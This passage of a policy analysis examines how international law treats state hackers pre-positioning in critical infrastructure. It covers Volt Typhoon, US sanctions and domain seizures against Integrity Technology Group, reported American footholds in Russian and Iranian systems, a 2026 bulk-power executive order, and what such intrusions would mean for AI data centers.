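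The first condition is also uncertain. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* considers whether a state uses force when it gets into a rival's grid through a supplier of control systems and later causes prolonged blackouts. The argument that a blackout amounts to force is much stronger if it lasts several weeks than if it is as short as Ukraine's. China has said little about what it would count as force. A paper by Julian Ku for the Hoover Institution found that China's first official strategy for international cyberspace, published in March 2017, barely addressed the law on force beyond calling on states to respect the Charter.

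### The 2015 UN norm

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations, including Americans and Chinese, agreed on a set of voluntary norms. Under one of them, a state should not conduct or support activity that violates its legal obligations and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise impairs its use in serving the public.

An unused foothold has not damaged or impaired anything, so the norm does not clearly cover it. The norm also refers to obligations under international law, which are themselves in dispute. The European think tank interface calls the existing norms "prohibitively ambiguous" from an operational point of view and wants more concrete guidance for policymakers.

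A norm against pre-positioning would fill the gap, but states would have trouble checking compliance and would have to distinguish pre-positioning from espionage, which most of them want to continue. The United States and China reached a narrower agreement in 2015. They agreed to limit the theft of intellectual property and promised to work on norms, but did not address access to infrastructure such as water systems.

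### What the victim may do

These disagreements matter most for the stronger responses.

| Response | What the state must be able to show | Can it use this against an unused foothold? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the intruder | Nothing under international law | Yes |
| Accuse, impose sanctions or expel diplomats | Usually nothing, though a false accusation damages its credibility | Yes |
| Take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful | That the other state is responsible for a breach of international law | Perhaps on the French view, but hardly on the British one |
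| Use force in self-defence | That an armed attack has begun or is imminent, and that only force can stop it | Almost never |

Countermeasures must be proportionate and must aim to make the other state stop. If Britain disabled a foreign server that controlled footholds in British utilities, it might not need to call this a countermeasure, because in Britain's view there is no rule of sovereignty to break. A state that takes this narrow view gives up a legal complaint about footholds but is freer to reply in kind. Japan also relies on the legal latitude that the Tallinn approach leaves. Lawfare reports that Japan's new law on active cyber defence authorises officials to enter and neutralise computers remotely.

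Self-defence is much harder to justify. The Tallinn Manual treats an attack using remotely triggered malware as not imminent while the state is only acquiring the ability to carry it out. The attack becomes imminent if the state has decided to go ahead and the victim must act now or lose the chance to defend itself. US agencies said Volt Typhoon was preparing for a possible war or crisis, which does not meet that test.

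Force must also be necessary. A government could hardly call it necessary to bomb a hacking unit if a utility could have shut the hackers out by changing its passwords. The United States' warning in Geneva that it might regard pre-positioning as an act of war is therefore better understood as a political signal than as a statement of what the law allows.

### American footholds abroad

The United States has reportedly done what it accuses China of doing. In June 2019 the New York Times reported that American hackers had placed code inside Russia's power grid, more aggressively than before and partly as a warning to Moscow. President Trump called the report untrue and its publication "a virtual act of treason".

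In 2016 the same newspaper described Nitro Zeus, the contingency plan against Iran. American hackers had prepared to disable Iran's air defences, communications and important parts of its power grid. The United States shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear agreement.

There is much weaker evidence for a third claim, that the United States planted malware in the power grid of its ally Japan in case Japan ever turned against it. *Nation-States and Their Cyber Operations in Planting of Malware in Other Countries* (Chung, 2018) opens with this claim, but its source is a character's line in a film about Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor. The scene still illustrates why even friendly governments might worry.

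These reports weaken an American complaint about the Chinese intrusions, although one state's breach does not excuse another's. Customary international law develops from what states do in the belief that the law permits it. The more often powerful states enter each other's grids and defend their right to do so, the harder it is for one of them to claim that a rule forbids it.

The reports also help China politically. After the US announcement about Chinese hackers in October 2026, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused Washington of double standards, according to The Tribune's *US disrupts Chinese-linked hacking network, seizes 7 domains*. Exame's *EUA apreendem sete domínios ligados a hackers chineses; entenda* (2026) quotes a milder part of her answer, in which she said China wanted to work with the United States against online risks.

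### The American replies

Defenders of the American operations can argue that elected leaders authorised them. In 2018 Congress confirmed that the military may conduct secret cyber operations short of war, including to deter attacks on the United States. An operation that political leaders know about is less likely to cause a blackout by accident, and the American delegation in Geneva doubted whether China's leaders fully understood what their hackers were doing. Still, Congress's approval does not reduce the danger to a Russian engineer who finds American code in a substation, and China's hackers may also have had orders.

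A better reply is that the United States would use its access only during an armed conflict and only against targets that the laws of war allow. Those laws forbid attacks on civilian objects but allow attacks on some facilities that also serve civilians, if the military gain justifies the harm. A power station that supplies an airbase may qualify. Wray's complaint about Chinese plans to hit civilians relies on this distinction.

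The distinction helps the United States in Littleton, where the military value of the target is hard to see. It helps less on Guam, where the Navy is the power authority's largest customer and China could make the same legal argument that American planners would make about a Russian grid. Outsiders also cannot check either side's restraint, because lawful and unlawful wartime strikes require largely the same access.

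The last reply is that American footholds deter attacks. If Russia or China believes that the United States could answer a blackout with another one, it may decide not to cause one. This explains why American officials might have wanted Moscow to learn about the operation in 2019. But China could defend Volt Typhoon in the same terms, so the reply does not distinguish the two countries' conduct. It is also an argument for keeping footholds, which is hard to reconcile with a demand that China give up its own.

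The United States can still object consistently by saying that pre-positioning in civilian utilities is dangerous whoever does it, and by offering to limit its own. It has not publicly made that offer.

### Sanctions and seizures

The United States has mostly responded in ways that do not require breaching international law. It publicly named the group in 2023 and 2024, and the FBI removed the KV botnet's malware from American routers. The government then took measures against companies that support Chinese hackers, though the best-known of these measures concern groups other than Volt Typhoon.

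In January 2025 the Treasury Department sanctioned Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company whose systems another Chinese group, Flax Typhoon, had used to break into American and European organisations. The sanctions froze any property the company had in the United States and generally barred Americans from doing business with it, according to *Treasury Sanctions Technology Company for Support to Malicious Cyber Group*. Foreign banks that dealt with the company also risked penalties. The department acted under an American executive order on harmful cyber activity, so it did not need to prove a violation of sovereignty.

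The company said the accusations had no basis in fact. The Treasury Department wrote that sanctions are ultimately meant to change behaviour, but a company that works for the Chinese government may have little property in the United States to lose.

In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized internet domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. It attributed the platforms to QTFY, the group that had broken into Energy Department laboratories, and said that a company in Nanjing employed the group. Other victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate.

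On 8 October the Justice Department (2026) announced a second set of seizures, this time against Integrity Technology Group. The FBI took control of seven domains behind Microscan, which searched networks for weaknesses, and FishHub, which used deceptive emails to break into them. Integrity had used Microscan in 2022 to scan a South Carolina power company, among others, but according to the Tribune, the court documents did not establish that the hackers had got in. The department had not announced any criminal charges.

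On the same day, CISA and its partners published an advisory about Integrity Technology. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that hackers affiliated with Beijing were embedding themselves in critical infrastructure "with the aim of disrupting critical functions at a future time of their choosing", according to ExecutiveGov. The agencies interpret Volt Typhoon the same way. But the advisory emphasised the theft of sensitive data, and the confirmed victims of FishHub were about 20 universities in Taiwan. Butera's statement may be true of China's hackers as a whole, but the Integrity Technology case adds little evidence for it.

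### What the measures achieved

The FBI dismantled Integrity Technology Group's network of hijacked devices in September 2024, and the United States sanctioned the company four months later, but neither measure put it out of business. According to Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026), the hackers were still running FishHub in March 2026. Nobody can tell how much more they would have done without the American measures.

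Volt Typhoon also carried on after the public accusations and the loss of the KV botnet. The latest measures may not last either, since a domain name is cheap to replace. The October seizures may have hurt the hackers more by cutting them off from computers they had already infected, though the hackers could rebuild that access with new domains.

The FBI argues that action against contractors makes hacking harder for the Chinese state, but critics doubt that it makes it much harder. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat* acknowledges that US Cyber Command disrupted Islamic State's propaganda and some criminal gangs, but argues that China's system of contractors, universities and technology companies is too large for the same approach. The August and October cases support this, since two companies in different cities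 were running separate hacking tools. The article also criticises cuts to CISA's staff and budget, which would matter more if the United States cannot reduce the number of hacking attempts.

In *The Cyber Gap* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026), Ferren, Segal and Doshi agree that the United States lacks adequate defences and a credible deterrent. They still want it to impose costs on Chinese operations, gather better information about them, strengthen networks and rebuild the federal workforce.

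A response should also match what the hackers were doing. *A Tale of Two Typhoons* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2025) treats diagnosis as the starting point for dealing with China's different campaigns. Sanctions on a company that helps with spying might make spying more expensive, but China's armed forces would not learn from them what would follow if someone switched off the water on Guam.

### The bulk-power order

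On 26 August 2026, the day of the first seizures, Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the American power grid. His order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), is Executive Order 14421 in the Federal Register, though some summaries call it 14420. It warns that foreign equipment might contain "digital backdoors" and says that data centers and AI have made the country more dependent on reliable electricity.

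The order did not ban anything immediately. The energy secretary may prohibit a purchase, import or installation only after deciding that two conditions hold:

- The equipment, or its software or remote maintenance, comes from a company that is subject to a "Covered Foreign Entity". The term includes countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, and others that the secretary may add.
- The transaction creates an undue risk of sabotage, unauthorised access, supply disruption or similar harm.

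The secretary can also order utilities to isolate or remove equipment they already have, after considering whether safe replacements exist. National Law Review's *President Trump Reissues First-Term Executive Order Targeting Foreign-Produced Bulk Power System Equipment* questions whether the emergency law behind the order allows this if an American utility owns the equipment outright. It also notes that Trump issued a similar order in 2020. That order led to a single ban on certain Chinese equipment serving important defence sites, and the Biden administration revoked the ban in 2021.

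The Energy Department asked for comments by 9 October 2026 and must publish rules by 24 December, according to Mayer Brown's *Department Of Energy Issues Request For Information* (2026). Trabish (2026), in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, reports that the industry supports the aim of securing the grid but objects that the order restricts equipment by where it comes from rather than by what it can do.

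That criticism is particularly relevant to Volt Typhoon. The group used stolen passwords and flaws in ordinary firewalls, so it did not need a Chinese transformer with a hidden back door. The order would not have protected Littleton, because it excludes local distribution. It addresses a different risk, that a supplier might misuse its legitimate remote access or be forced to do so by its government.

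The order could still affect an AI company. Its list includes protective relays, large transformers, battery storage, backup generators and "uninterruptible power supply systems supporting critical infrastructure". But the order covers items used in the grid's substations, control rooms and power stations, so the Energy Department will have to decide in its rules whether a data center's own batteries count. A company that builds its own power plant is more likely to be covered.

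The order could also make outages longer for sites that lose a transformer, because the wait for new ones is already long and the order may shut out some suppliers. Whether the order is worth that risk depends on how likely a hidden back door is, and the order contains no examples of one.

### The study on deterrence

In July 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a more deliberate approach. The Pentagon would write a strategy to "reestablish a credible deterrence" against cyberattacks on American critical infrastructure, as Defense One's *SASC to Pentagon* (2025) reported. According to DefenseScoop, the strategy would have drawn on "the full spectrum of military operations".

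The defence act that Trump signed on 18 December 2025 requires less than an earlier version, which called for a strategy and covered infrastructure in general. Section 1543 requires a study on raising the cost of cyberattacks on defence critical infrastructure and reducing the incentives for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. A small-town utility may not count as defence critical infrastructure, even though US agencies found Volt Typhoon in one.

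The study does not appear to have been published by early November 2026. The Pentagon may have given Congress a version in private, since parts of the study would probably be secret. The public therefore cannot yet tell whether the Pentagon thinks American footholds abroad are a good way to discourage Chinese ones.

### What would change at an AI site

An American AI company's data center has no special status in international law. If it is in Virginia, the United States can complain about an intrusion as it could about one in a bank. If it is in the United Arab Emirates, where Amazon has sites, any sovereignty complaint would be the Emirates' to make, even though the company and perhaps the most valuable models were American. The two governments might want different responses, partly because the Emirates also trade with China.

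A private company that owns the infrastructure can remove the intruder from its own systems and pay a supplier to do the same, but American law generally forbids it to break into the intruder's computers in return. The company may also want to keep the break-in quiet, because customers and investors could react badly. A government that wants to accuse another country might then depend on evidence that the company doesn't want to publish.

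A foothold would be more serious if the site had a military or intelligence customer. If the armed forces used the site to analyse intelligence, interrupting it could interfere with national defence, one of the government functions that concerned the Tallinn experts. The site would also be more likely to count as defence critical infrastructure. But military use could make the site a lawful target in a war, and China could describe a foothold there as preparation against a military objective. That description would be harder to dismiss than it was in Littleton.

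The company and the government may disagree about when to remove an intruder. Littleton let investigators watch the intruders for about a month. A company three weeks into a large training run might refuse to leave someone in its cooling controls for even one night, and would probably be right to. Investigators would then have less evidence about the intruder's purpose at a time when officials might be demanding a response. But removing the intruder also eases that pressure, because it gives the government time to find out who was responsible.

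Officials could also ask China about a foothold. In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel seems best suited to accidents, such as an AI system doing damage that nobody ordered. A stolen password at a water company might not count as an AI incident unless both governments agreed to treat attacks on AI data centers that way.

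Asking about a hidden foothold also tells the intruder that someone has found it, and China can simply repeat its standing denial. American officials would do better to ask after the utility had changed its passwords and saved its records. The channel would be more useful if an AI site lost power during a crisis over Taiwan and nobody knew why. China could say within hours that it was not responsible. Washington might not believe it, but officials could check the claim against the utility's records before deciding on a response.
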